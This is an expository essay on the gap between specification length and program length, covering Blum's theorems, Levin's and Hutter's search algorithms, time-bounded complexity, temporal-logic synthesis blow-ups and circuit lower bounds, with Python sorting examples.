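Manuel Blum had found the same effect in programming languages in "On the Size of Machines" (1967). Take any infinite list of programs that a computer can generate, and any computable function f. Then some program p on the list has an equivalent program q, usually not on the list, such that p is longer than f(|q|). To construct q, let it go down the list until it reaches a program longer than f of q's own length, and then run that program. (A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene allows a program to refer to its own text.)

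The program p might be long only because it is badly written, but for a language L in which every program halts, we can compare the shortest programs instead. Given n, we list all L programs of length up to f(n) and define a new behaviour. On input i, it runs the i-th program on the list with input i and returns 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. For inputs beyond the end of the list, it returns 0. This behaviour differs from every program on the list, so an L program for it must be longer than f(n). Such a program exists as long as L can express finite tables, since only finitely many outputs are not 0. In a general language, we can specify the same behaviour with just an interpreter for L, the function f and the number n, which together take about log₂ n bits plus a constant.

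This matters for proof assistants because Lean and Coq accept a function as part of their logic only after establishing that it halts. A function that never returned could otherwise be used to prove a contradiction. Their functions therefore form a language like L, and some behaviours have a short program in Python but only an extremely long function in Coq. The behaviours in the proof of Blum's theorem are contrived and take far too long to compute, and the theorem doesn't show that any useful program must be much longer in Coq.

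Engineers can also get around this by writing the program in a general language, treating its text as data and proving in the proof assistant that running it gives the right results. For the behaviour above, only finitely many inputs require running an L program, and each of those runs ends, so a proof can follow every run step by step. This keeps the program short but makes the proof gigantic.

### A verified implementation restores the bound

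The lower bound holds even for a specification S that isn't checkable, provided that some program has been proved to meet it. Let T be a proof system, and suppose someone has proved in T that a program p halts on every input x with an output that S accepts. Another program, which doesn't contain p, can take an input x, go through all possible texts in order of length, and use T's checker to test whether each is a valid proof. When it finds a proof of a statement of the form S(x, y), with a particular number in place of y, it returns that number.

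The search always ends. Running p on x takes finitely many steps, and T can follow them one by one to prove that p's output is, say, 3. Since T also proves that p's output always satisfies S, it proves S(x, 3). A proof of S(x, y) for some y therefore exists, and the search reaches it or an earlier one. If T proves only true statements, the output is acceptable. Write t for the length of T's checker in bits and c for the few lines that run the search. Then

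K(simplest acceptable behaviour) ≤ |S| + t + c

T can be any system that can reason about finite computations, which includes every system people use to verify software. In an interactive program, an early choice can rule out every later one, as in the seat-booking example. The search can avoid this by looking for a proof that some program q meets S on every history and then running q. In that case, c includes a definition of the language in which q is written. Hutter uses a similar search through proofs to obtain fast programs.

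The bound doesn't depend on the proof's length, because the search program includes the proof checker but not the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports an extreme case, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced the proof, found with the help of the company's model Claude, in November 2026. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is a small section of its code, and programmers have written several versions of it in different languages.

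One of the smallest kernels in serious use, that of John Harrison's proof assistant HOL Light, is about 400 lines of OCaml, or 16,000 characters at 40 characters a line. So if a thousand-line specification has a verified implementation, some acceptable behaviour has a program of about 56,000 characters plus the search code. For a ten-line specification the limit is more than 16,400 characters, nearly all of which is the kernel, so the bound is almost uninformative.

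The 215-state machine, which lists proofs in ZF, suggests how much smaller a checker could be. Its table takes about 4,200 bits, or 525 bytes. But it looks only for a contradiction, and a specification would have to be written in the bare language of set theory or include its own definitions. The machine's size is a better guide to the size of a logical theory than to that of a practical tool.

### Why the busy beaver is no exception

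The number BB(n) has a program that prints it, and the specification "y = BB(n)" is far shorter than this program when n is large. This looks like a counterexample to the bound for verified software. But `print(b)`, where b is the right number, counts as a verified implementation only if T proves that BB(n) = b. If T did, the search through proofs would print the value with a program of about log₂ n + t + c bits, where c now includes the definition of B. Every program that prints the value has more than n − u bits, so

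n − u < log₂ n + t + c

The inequality fails once n is large enough, so T can't prove the value. The bound implies that such unprovable values exist. Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem rests on the same idea. For n = 5, the inequality holds easily, and a Coq proof of the value exists.

A stronger system can prove more values, but by the inequality its checker must be longer, by roughly one bit for each extra state. In the other direction, Shen shows that for each n, one true universal statement of complexity at most n implies, within ordinary arithmetic, all true universal statements whose complexity is lower by at least a constant. (The complexity of such a statement is the length of the shortest program whose failure to halt is provably equivalent to it.) To establish BB(n), it is enough to know which n-state machines never halt, and each machine's table takes about 2n log₂(4n + 1)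 bits. So a single extra axiom of about that length is enough to prove the value. Whoever adds the axiom has to trust it without a proof in the old system, much as someone has to read and trust a specification.

### Should specifications be executable?

Software engineers debated a related question in the *Software Engineering Journal*, whether specifications should be executable. In "Specifications Are Not (Necessarily) Executable" (1989), Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones objected to writing specifications only in languages that a computer can run. They argued that this sacrifices expressive power, including convenient ways to state requirements, such as using negation or defining one operation as the inverse of another. Norbert Fuchs replied in "Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable" (1992). He rewrote their examples in an executable, declarative form and claimed that this hardly changed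 their structure or level of abstraction. Many of his versions generate candidate answers and test them.

A program that generates candidates and tests each one can make any checkable specification executable. This adds only a constant to the specification's length, so Fuchs is right about the length of every checkable specification. The negation of a checkable condition is also checkable, and a search can find inverses. For example, a specification of decryption can say that y is the message whose encryption is x, and the program that tries every message is only slightly longer.

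Hayes and Jones are right that some specifications have no executable version of similar length. For each fixed n, some program meets the specification "y = BB(n)", but for large n any such program has to be vastly longer than the specification. However, it follows from the proof search that if a specification is more than t + c bits shorter than every program that meets it, then no program can be proved in T to meet it. Engineers who intend to verify their software in T can therefore save at most t + c bits by using a notation that isn't executable.

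For short specifications, though, t + c is large compared with the specification itself. With HOL Light's kernel it is at least 16,000 characters, so ten lines with an unbounded quantifier could still replace several hundred lines of executable text. Fuchs could not then use the argument from length to justify preferring the longer version.

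## How longer programs save running time

The search programs in the proofs above are short and correct, but far too slow to use. Engineers replace them with faster programs, which are often longer. Sorting a list shows how much time a longer program can save and how much extra text that takes.

A sorted list y has to meet two conditions: it contains the same items as the input x, and no item is smaller than the one before it. Python's standard library has a function that generates every arrangement of a list, so the specification can be

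```
from itertools import*
y in permutations(x) and all(a<=b for a,b in zip(y,y[1:]))
```

The search program goes through the arrangements and returns the first one that is in order:

```
from itertools import*
def f(x):
 for y in permutations(x):
  if all(a<=b for a,b in zip(y,y[1:])):return y
```

Twenty different items have 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) arrangements. If the input is in reverse order, the sorted arrangement comes last, and a computer that tests a billion arrangements a second needs 77 years to reach it.

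Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items:

```
def f(x):
 if len(x)<2:return x
 m=len(x)//2
 a,b=f(x[:m]),f(x[m:])
 y=[]
 while a and b:y.append((a if a[0]<=b[0] else b).pop(0))
 return y+a+b
```

Quicksort puts everything smaller than the first item before it and everything else after it, then sorts the two groups in the same way:

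```
def f(x):return x and f([a for a in x[1:]if a<x[0]])+[x[0]]+f([a for a in x[1:]if a>=x[0]])
```

| Text | Characters | Most work for 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 81 | |
| Search program | 107 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements |
| Merge sort | 144 | 69 comparisons |
| Quicksort | 91 | 380 comparisons |

Merge sort is 37 characters longer than the search program, but quicksort is 16 characters shorter than it and also finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. So a fast program doesn't have to be longer than a slow one. Sorting has a short specification and short programs because it is a simple behaviour, and some of those programs happen to be fast. Python's own sorting routine takes more than a thousand lines of C, including comments, but the extra length brings smaller gains, such as sorting faster when stretches of the list are already in order.

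### The price of speed in bits

Time-bounded complexity makes the tradeoff between program length and running time precise. Let t be a limit on running time that may depend on input length, such as n² steps for an input of length n. The time-bounded complexity K^t of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that computes it within that limit on every input.

Raising the time limit can admit new programs and excludes none, so K^t can only fall or stay the same. Once the limit is at least the running time of the shortest program overall, K^t equals K. K^t − K is therefore the number of extra bits needed to meet the time limit. For sorting in Python with a time limit proportional to n² steps, this difference is at most 728 bits, the full length of the quicksort program. The true difference must be much smaller, since any sorting program needs most of that text.

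The number of extra bits needed to meet a time limit can also be as large as we like. The previous section built a behaviour that differs from every program on a list. If the list contains all programs of up to m bits, and we stop each run at the time limit t, the same construction gives a behaviour that no program on the list computes within the limit, so its K^t is greater than m. But a slow program for it needs to contain only the number m, a program for t and some fixed text. If m is a million, it takes 20 bits to write, and the shortest program that meets the time limit is close to a million bits longer than the slow one.

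That behaviour is contrived, but cryptography offers more natural candidates. Suppose g is a published function that scrambles 64-bit numbers, never gives two numbers the same result, and has no known shortcut for working backwards. Given x, the task is to find the y for which g(y) = x. Trying every y takes up to 2⁶⁴ steps, or 585 years at a billion a second. A program could look up the answer at once in a table of all the answers, but the table would occupy about 148 exabytes.

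A compromise between the two relies on the fact that g never merges two numbers. Applying it repeatedly therefore leads back to the starting point, so all the numbers lie on closed loops. In advance, we go round every loop and mark a point every 2³² steps, storing each marked point along with the one before it. To undo g at x, we walk forward from x to the next marked point, jump back to the previous one, and walk forward again until we reach the number just before x. (A loop with no marked point is short enough to walk all the way round.) This takes about four seconds and a table of roughly 69 gigabytes. The specification stays the same size, while the implementation grows from a few lines to about 69 gigabytes to save 585 years of running time.

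Nobody can prove that such a function needs the table, because g might have a shortcut that no one has found. Leonid Levin's web page *Hardness of Search Problems* lists the search for short, fast programs as a standard search problem, along with factoring and finding short proofs. Their solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long it takes to produce an object from a short description. For a slack of s bits, an object's depth is the running time of the fastest program for it that is at most s bits longer than the shortest. In terms of K^t, it is the lowest time limit t at which K^t exceeds the length of the shortest program by no more than s bits. A string of ten thousand ones is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because a program that contains it verbatim is about as short as any other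 and runs fast. An object is deep if every short program for it is slow. In *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett explains that he wanted to capture the internal evidence of a nontrivial history found in organised natural objects. Measures based on entropy miss this.

### Levin's universal search

For a single value of x, we can shorten the search for y by writing part of the answer into the program. If the program contains the first ten bits of y, only 2⁵⁴ candidates remain, and the search takes about 208 days in place of 585 years. Each further bit of text halves the time. Levin's measure, Kt (which is different from K^t), uses this rate of exchange:

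Kt(y) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ T, over all programs p that produce y

Here l(p) is the length of p in bits and T is the number of steps p takes. K^t is the length of the shortest program that produces the string within a fixed time limit, while Kt is the minimum of l(p) + log₂ T, so a program can run about a thousand times longer without increasing the sum if it is ten bits shorter.

Levin's universal search finds an answer by running programs in order of this combined measure of length and running time. He described it in a two-page Russian paper. Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) recounts that the same paper contained his independent discovery of NP-completeness, the property of being among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. In phase i, the search runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, so each extra bit halves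 a program's time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. The programs mark their own endings, so no program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^(−l(p)) therefore add up to at most one, and phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

Suppose a 10-bit program finds the answer in 1,000 steps, including the check. In phase 19 it gets 2⁹ = 512 steps, which is too few. In phase 20 it gets 1,024 and succeeds. All the phases through phase 20 take fewer than 2²¹ steps in total, or about two million. In general, if p solves the problem in T steps, the universal search needs at most a small multiple of 2^l(p) × T steps.

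The factor 2^l(p) doesn't depend on the input, so universal search is only a constant factor slower than the best program for the problem, even though it isn't given that program. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) restates the bound for a solver facing a task it has never seen, and points out that one might expect a "no free lunch" theorem to forbid such a solver. But the factor grows exponentially with the program's length. For our quicksort program it is 2⁷²⁸, or about 10²¹⁹. The search also covers plain trial and error, since for each possible answer there is a program that just prints it.

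Hutter gives an example of how large a hidden constant factor can be. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity describes a simpler method than Levin's, in which the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on. This slows the k-th program by a factor of 2ᵏ, which looks much worse than Levin's method when k is large. But Levin's search is itself a program on the list, so the simpler method is at most a fixed factor slower. In practice that factor is very large, and Hutter recommends Levin's method.

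Universal search works only if outputs are quick to check. Sorting qualifies because checking that a list is in order and has the right items takes little more time than reading it. Matrix multiplication isn't known to qualify, because no one has found a guaranteed way to check a product that is much faster than calculating it.

### Hutter's theorem

Hutter's algorithm drops this restriction. Instead of checking each output, it looks for a proof that a program is right on all inputs. It starts from an exact specification, such as a slow program p*, and divides its time between three tasks:

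- One tenth goes to listing all proofs in a fixed proof system, in order of length. When a proof shows that some program p computes the same function as p*, and that its running time never exceeds a bound t_p, the pair goes on a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating the time bounds of all the listed programs for the current input, with less time for longer programs, and noting which program has the lowest bound so far.
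- The remaining eight tenths go to running the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then from the start again for 2, 4, 8 and so on. When a run finishes, its output is the answer.

Hutter proved that the total time for an input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p with such a proof. The 5 comes from the third task. In the worst case a run just fails to finish and the next one has twice as many steps, so all the runs together take up to 4 · t_p(x) steps. Since they get only eight tenths of the time, the total is 4 / 0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). Giving the third task a larger share brings the factor as close to 4 as we like, at the cost of larger constants d_p and c_p.

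Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The school method takes about 2n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, and Volker Strassen found one that takes some multiple of n^2.81. Even if we give Hutter's algorithm only the school method, its running time grows no faster than n^2.81. If someone later proves that a correct method with n² log n steps exists, then Hutter's algorithm already runs that fast, up to constants.

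The constants are enormous. Hutter's estimate of d_p is 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(t_p) is the length of the program that calculates the bound. His estimate of c_p is 40 · 2^(l + 1) times a multiple of l², where l is the length of the proof in bits. Even if the correctness proof for a fast program is 1,000 characters long, which would be remarkably short, c_p is more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps. Hutter points out that an algorithm that remembers its progress between inputs takes these steps only once, but no computer will ever finish them.

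Hutter's algorithm is a short, fixed program plus the specification. If the specification is the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, the whole algorithm is only a constant number of bits longer than that program, and its running time still meets the bound above. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest, in the sense that longer programs save at most a finite number of steps and can't improve the rate at which running time grows. Speed therefore requires only a constant number of extra bits if the time limit includes a generous fixed delay. The extra length is large only when the limit applies to every input from the start, as it does in practice.

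The text of a fast program can be seen as the stored result of a search. Shipping merge sort spares every user a fixed search of perhaps 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps. The extra text can also reduce the factor of 5. A programmer who finds a fast algorithm and proves it correct does the same job as the first of Hutter's three tasks, but guesses much better than a procedure that lists all proofs in order of length. Hutter suggests that more capable theorem provers could reduce the constants in the same way.

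The theorem has two limits. First, if no good bound on the running time of a program p is quick to calculate, the algorithm can use the running time itself as the bound, but it may then be slower than p by a huge factor, 5 + d_p. Second, Hutter's algorithm is correct if its proof system proves only true statements, but the system can't prove that the algorithm is correct. Such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A team that wanted to verify the algorithm would therefore need a stronger system.

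### Behaviours with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from the same year as his result on program sizes, seems to contradict Hutter's. Blum proved that for any computable function r, there is a behaviour for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one, with r setting how much faster. Suppose r(m) = 2ᵐ. If a program takes T steps on an input and the faster program takes T′, then 2^T′ is at most T on all but finitely many inputs. On those inputs, when the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the faster one takes at most 1,000. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

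There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the programs in the sequence must get longer and longer. For any program with such a behaviour, there is a longer one whose running time grows more slowly. No program can generate the whole sequence.

Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict Blum's speed-up theorem because it ignores programs without a correctness proof. For one of Blum's behaviours, the theorem guarantees a program q that is exponentially faster than Hutter's algorithm. If the proof system could prove q correct, Hutter's algorithm would be at most a constant factor slower than q plus a fixed delay, which contradicts the exponential gap on large inputs. So the system can't prove q correct, and no team could ship q as an implementation verified in that system. Among programs that can be verified there, running time always has a best growth rate, up to a constant factor,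 even if nobody knows what it is.

### Logic and control

Without using complexity theory, programmers drew a similar distinction between what a program computes and how fast it does so. In *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, Robert Kowalski (1979) divided an algorithm into a logic component, which states the knowledge needed to solve a problem, and a control component, which determines how to use that knowledge. Changing the control affects only efficiency. He argued that programs would be correct more often and easier to improve if their text kept the two components separate.

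One of his examples is the Fibonacci numbers, in which the first two numbers are 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that works backwards, reducing each number to the two before it, calculates the same numbers repeatedly and makes about 205 million calls to find the 40th. A program that works forwards from the first two needs 38 additions. Both programs use the same logic, and the difference in running time comes from a few words of control that specify the direction.

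Kowalski had more difficulty with sorting, which he defined as finding a permutation that is ordered. He described a better way of using this definition than testing complete arrangements: the program builds an arrangement one item at a time and abandons it as soon as an item is out of order. At worst, this takes about 10 million tests for 20 items, or a hundredth of a second at a billion tests a second, but about 1,100 years for 60 items. Kowalski concluded that none of the control strategies makes this definition an acceptable sorting algorithm, but the simplest one is efficient if the logic is that of quicksort.

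So the extra text that makes a program faster can belong to the logic. The quicksort definition states that we may sort a list by splitting it around one item and sorting the parts separately. This follows from the original definition, so it adds no information about which outputs are right, but writing it down means the computer doesn't have to derive it. Kowalski acknowledged that one analysis may put into the logic what another puts into the control. He preferred to leave as much as possible to the control, so that the logic could state the problem more clearly and be more obviously correct.

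Databases successfully answer queries that don't say how to find the answer. A user can ask for the names of all suppliers of pens, and the system decides whether to start with the suppliers or with the pens. The part of the system that makes this decision is a large program, but every query shares it, so it adds only a constant to the total length.

Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, applied the idea to whole systems. They adopted Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental difficulties but rejected his view that most of the remaining difficulty is essential. They count complexity as essential only if it is part of the users' problem and a development team would have to deal with it even in an ideal world where performance doesn't matter. In that world, the team would write down the formal requirements and execute them directly.

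Under this definition, a system has to store what users have entered if it may need the data later. Everything it can recalculate from those entries is accidental, including every cache. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure looks up the result of a slow calculation in a cache, and fills the cache if the result is missing. Without the cache, the procedure shrinks to a single line that returns the same values. The order in which things happen is also accidental, because users rarely mention it.

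Moseley and Marks accept that real systems need some of this machinery, mostly for performance, but recommend keeping it in a separate part of the program that the rest never refers to. If someone deletes that part, the system should still work correctly, though perhaps unacceptably slowly. The remaining program is a much more practical version of the simplest acceptable program than a search program is. Hayes and Jones object that some specifications can't be executed. Moseley and Marks reply that, in their experience, few problems call for such specifications, and that programmers can keep these in their natural form and add a separate part that can run.

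Their central claim is that the vast majority of the stored data in typical systems is accidental, and that much code exists only to manage stored data or to specify the order of events, but they give no counts. They also name other reasons for unnecessary length, including duplicated code, code that never runs and poor languages, so even on their account speed doesn't explain everything an implementation adds to its specification.

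Moseley and Marks make one exception to the idea that a specification should leave out whatever a program could recalculate. In a game, the position of a computer-controlled opponent follows from its starting point and all the player's moves so far, so a specification could define it as a function of that whole history. But most people would find it easier to read a rule that gives the opponent's next position from its current one, so Moseley and Marks suggest treating the stored position in such cases as if it were essential.

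## Temporal logic, automata and circuits: size gaps that can be proved

For programs in general, we can rarely prove that a fast implementation has to be long. The scrambling function in the previous section might have a shortcut that nobody has found. For programs with a fixed number of internal states, and for some kinds of circuit, we can calculate the size of the smallest implementation, which is sometimes astronomically larger than the specification. However, these results often measure size by something other than the length of the program's text.

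Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977, describes signals that are on or off at each step of an endless run. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four main operators:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

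For a program with an input signal p and an output signal q, the formula

G(p ↔ X q)

requires q to repeat the value that p had one step earlier.

A transducer is a program with a finite number of states. At each step it reads the input signals, then uses a fixed table to set the output signals and choose its next state. Its size is its number of states. A transducer for the formula above needs two states, one for "p was on" and one for "p was off". The loose version G(p → X q) needs only one, because a transducer that leaves q on forever satisfies it.

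If we write n X's instead of one, q has to repeat p after a delay of n steps, and the transducer needs 2ⁿ states. The first n inputs can form 2ⁿ different sequences, and any two of them require different outputs at some point in the next n steps. If a transducer were in the same state after both, it would give the same outputs for the same further inputs, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. For n = 20, the formula has 26 symbols and the smallest transducer has 1,048,576 states.

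The same growth occurs in a more practical specification, which *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses as an example. It comes from an annual competition for synthesis tools, which build implementations directly from formulas. Each of 27 clients sends a signal when it has finished, and an output must come on once all of them have finished since the last time it was on, but not before. Suppose two different incomplete sets of finished clients lead to the same state, and client 5 is in the first set but not the second. If every client outside the first set then finishes, and no client sends anything after that, the output must come on in the first case, because all 27 have finished, but stay off in the second, because client 5 hasn't. The transducer can't do both from one state, so it needs a different state for each of the 134,217,727 incomplete sets.

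An automaton that only checks sequences of signals can need as many states as one that produces them. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite sequence and accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* shows that the smallest one for F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, which requires each of n signals to come on at least once, has 2ⁿ states. If each signal must come on infinitely often, n + 1 states are enough, because the automaton can look for p₁, then p₂ and so on in rotation, and any signal it misses will come again.

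### Two exponentials

Büchi automata can be nondeterministic, meaning a state may have several successors and the automaton accepts if any sequence of choices succeeds. Every LTL formula of length m has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(m) states, where O(m) is some fixed multiple of m. A transducer has to be deterministic, which can add a second exponential to the size.

Kupferman and Rosenberg, in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, recount a family of formulas that shows why. At each step the input is one of the letters a, b, c and d. A word is a string of n letters, each of them a or b, and c separates words. The formula ψₙ is true if d appears exactly once, a word and then an endless run of c's follow it, and the same word occurred earlier with a c on each side. For n = 2 it is

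```
(¬d) U (d ∧ X((a ∨ b) ∧ X((a ∨ b) ∧ X G c)))
∧ F(c ∧ ((X a ∧ G(d → X a)) ∨ (X b ∧ G(d → X b)))
      ∧ ((XX a ∧ G(d → XX a)) ∨ (XX b ∧ G(d → XX b)))
      ∧ XXX c)
```

The first line describes the ending. The rest describes a c followed by letters that match, in order, the letters after d, and then another c. Checking the i-th letter takes four runs of i X's, so the formula's length grows with n².

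To turn this into a task for a transducer, we add an output signal s and require

ψₙ ↔ G F s

so that s comes on infinitely often exactly when ψₙ is true. A transducer can do this by setting s at every c in the final run if the last word had occurred before.

Any word may follow d, so the transducer has to keep track of every word that has occurred before it. There are 2ⁿ words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets of words. If the transducer had fewer states than sets, two different sets would lead to the same state when d arrives. Some word belongs to only one of these two sets. If that word followed d, and then only c's forever, ψₙ would be true after one history and false after the other, but the transducer would produce the same outputs in both cases.

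| n | Words | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴, or more than 10³⁰⁸ |

The formula for n = 10 has about 600 symbols. Kupferman and Rosenberg also found formulas for similar languages whose length grows in proportion to n, by labelling each letter with its position in the word. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017), in *mochart10 fixes*, corrected some details of the shorter formulas when adding them to the software package Spot.

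If any transducer satisfies an LTL formula, then one with at most doubly exponentially many states does, so LTL never requires more than two exponentials. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, gave an algorithm that decides in doubly exponential time whether such a transducer exists. Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, credits Rosner with proving a year later that this problem is among the hardest solvable in that time.

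### Counting states overstates the size of a program

The task with 2¹⁰²⁴ states also has this implementation in Python, which takes the history as a string and turns s on whenever it finds a match:

```
import re
def f(h):return re.fullmatch(r'[abc]*c([ab]{10})c[abc]*d\1c+',h)
```

The program has 74 characters, about an eighth the length of the formula. It uses Python's regular expressions, in which `\1` stands for a repeat of the word found earlier. The number of states sets a minimum on memory, because a program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. Any program for this task therefore needs at least 1,024 bits, one for each possible word.

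Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, object to counting states for this reason. Their example is an n-bit binary counter, which has a small program but 2ⁿ states. They ask whether every specification that has an implementation has a small one, and they represent implementations as Turing machines that must write an output after each input before reading the next. A machine is small if its rule table and storage tape are both at most polynomial in the length of the formula, and fast if it always responds in polynomial time.

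Their main theorems are about computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL whose formulas can express that something happens in every possible future or in at least one. Their results for LTL are weaker.

| Logic | Every formula that has an implementation has one that is... | Relation to complexity classes |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | small | true if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME |
| CTL | small and fast | true if and only if EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly |
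| LTL | of exponential size | true if PSPACE = EXPTIME; would imply EXPSPACE = 2EXPTIME |
| LTL | of exponential size, with exponential response time | true if EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly; converse unproved |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE those it can solve with exponential memory. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME contain those it can solve in exponential and doubly exponential time, respectively. P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of an extra text of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length.

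Most researchers expect all the equalities and inclusions in the table to be false. If so, some CTL formulas have implementations but no small ones. Anyone who exhibited a family of such formulas would settle a famous open problem. Fearnley and colleagues take this as a sign that formulas that arise in practice probably have small implementations. That inference is rather weak, because a formula can lack a small implementation even if no one can prove it.

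For every LTL or CTL formula that has an implementation, a program can contain the formula and a synthesis algorithm, build the transducer and run it. If we count only the program's text, its length is that of the formula plus a constant. So the lower bound holds for these specifications even though no program can check their outputs one by one, since a property such as whether s comes on infinitely often depends on the whole future. Any larger size in the table must therefore come from limits on memory or time.

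The proof that small machines would exist if PSPACE = EXPTIME uses a search program. After each input, the machine goes through the possible outputs and takes the first one that leaves the rest of the specification achievable, a precaution the seat-booking program needed. The known test for an output takes exponential time and memory, but if PSPACE = EXPTIME, polynomial memory would be enough.

For fast machines, the proof uses formulas that require the first output to indicate whether a given computation will ever halt, which is an EXPTIME-hard question. A machine that responds in polynomial time can visit only polynomially many tape cells before it answers, so a longer tape doesn't help. Anything it can't compute in that time must already be in its text. So if EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly, the text of every fast machine for these formulas grows faster than any polynomial in the length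 of the formula, whereas a slow program needs only the formula and a constant amount of code. Under that assumption, K^t, the length of the shortest program that runs within a time limit, can be far greater than the length of the specification.

The first CTL theorem has a similar consequence for memory. If PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, there are formulas for which any machine with a polynomial tape needs program text of more than polynomial length, however long it takes to respond. So a program may be longer to save memory as well as to save time.

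### What synthesis tools produce

Synthesised programs can also be larger than any limit on time or memory requires. Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, compare three transducers for one component of a controller for the AMBA bus, which connects parts of a chip. The tool Acacia+ produces a transducer with 14 states and 61 cycles, which are closed paths that visit no state twice. Bounded synthesis, which raises a limit on the number of states until it finds a solution, produces one with 7 states and 19 cycles. Finkbeiner and Klein's method also limits the number of cycles, and produces one with 7 states and 7 cycles.

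They want simple transducers because many people find a program easier to understand than a temporal formula. They ask whether a program synthesised from a poorly understood formula deserves more trust than a well-understood program written by hand, and suggest that programmers should be able to inspect the synthesised one. Finkbeiner and Klein prove that some LTL formulas force the number of cycles to be triply exponential, so it can grow even faster than the number of states.

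*Natural Synthesis* avoids state tables by having language models write Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker, which tests whether a design satisfies a formula on every possible run, sends any counterexample back to the language model for repair. With up to two rounds of repair, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the competition's 1,586 problems, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. The program for the 27 clients is under twenty lines long and stores the set of finished clients in a 27-bit register.

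Many of the competition's problems have no implementation, and the task is then to prove that none exists. Of the problems that do have one, GPT-5.5 solved 640 before any repairs, so at least those 640 have implementations short enough for a model to write out. This fits Fearnley and colleagues' guess about practical formulas, though some of the unsolved problems might not have short implementations.

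### Circuits

A circuit of logic gates without feedback uses each gate once per input, so a long computation needs many gates. Circuit size therefore reflects both description length and computation time.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions need very large circuits. A function from 16 bits to one bit is defined by a table of 65,536 bits, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such functions. In a circuit with g gates, each gate performs one of 16 operations on two signals, which come from the 16 inputs or from other gates. There are at most (16 · (16 + g)²)^g such circuits, and for g = 2,400 this is less than 2⁶³⁵⁴⁵. So fewer than one function in 2¹⁹⁹⁰ has a circuit with 2,400 gates or fewer. For functions of n bits, a more careful count gives about 2ⁿ/n gates when n is large, and Oleg Lupanov later proved that about that many are always enough.

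Most of these functions don't have a short specification either, so the count doesn't yet show a gap. But we can use it to specify one function, the first in alphabetical order of their tables that no circuit with 2,400 gates or fewer computes. This description is an exact specification, and a short program can find the function by listing all the circuits. Any circuit for it has more than 2,400 gates and takes about 64,000 bits to write down in the same way. The extra bits only save time, since the short program would have to go through up to 2⁶³⁵⁴⁵ circuits.

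A more natural example than that function is finding a clique, which is a set of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis*, consider a specification whose input is a network with n points and a number k, and whose output marks k points that form a clique, if there are any. The specification says that there is a choice of k points in which every two are connected. The circuit that checks a given choice needs a number of gates proportional to n², or roughly 15,000 for a hundred points.

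If polynomial-size circuits could produce the marks, we could connect their outputs to the checker, and the combined circuit would determine whether the network contains a clique of size k. This problem is NP-complete, so every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, to its second level. Most researchers think no such collapse occurs. Under a stronger assumption, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, some specifications need circuits of exponential size.

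Such specifications seem to be uncommon in practice. Akshay and colleagues wrote a two-phase program whose first phase produces only polynomial-size circuits, and this phase was enough for a large majority of the public benchmarks.

*The Limitations and Power of NP-Oracle-Based Functional Synthesis Techniques* (2025) proves that every specification of size |F| with m output bits has a circuit of size O(|F| · m · 2^(2m)). The circuit can therefore be much larger than the specification only if there are many output bits.

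Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) show in *Presburger Functional Synthesis* that every specification in Boolean logic has a circuit of polynomial size if and only if NP is contained in P/poly. An unconditional proof that some of these specifications need larger circuits would therefore solve a major open problem.

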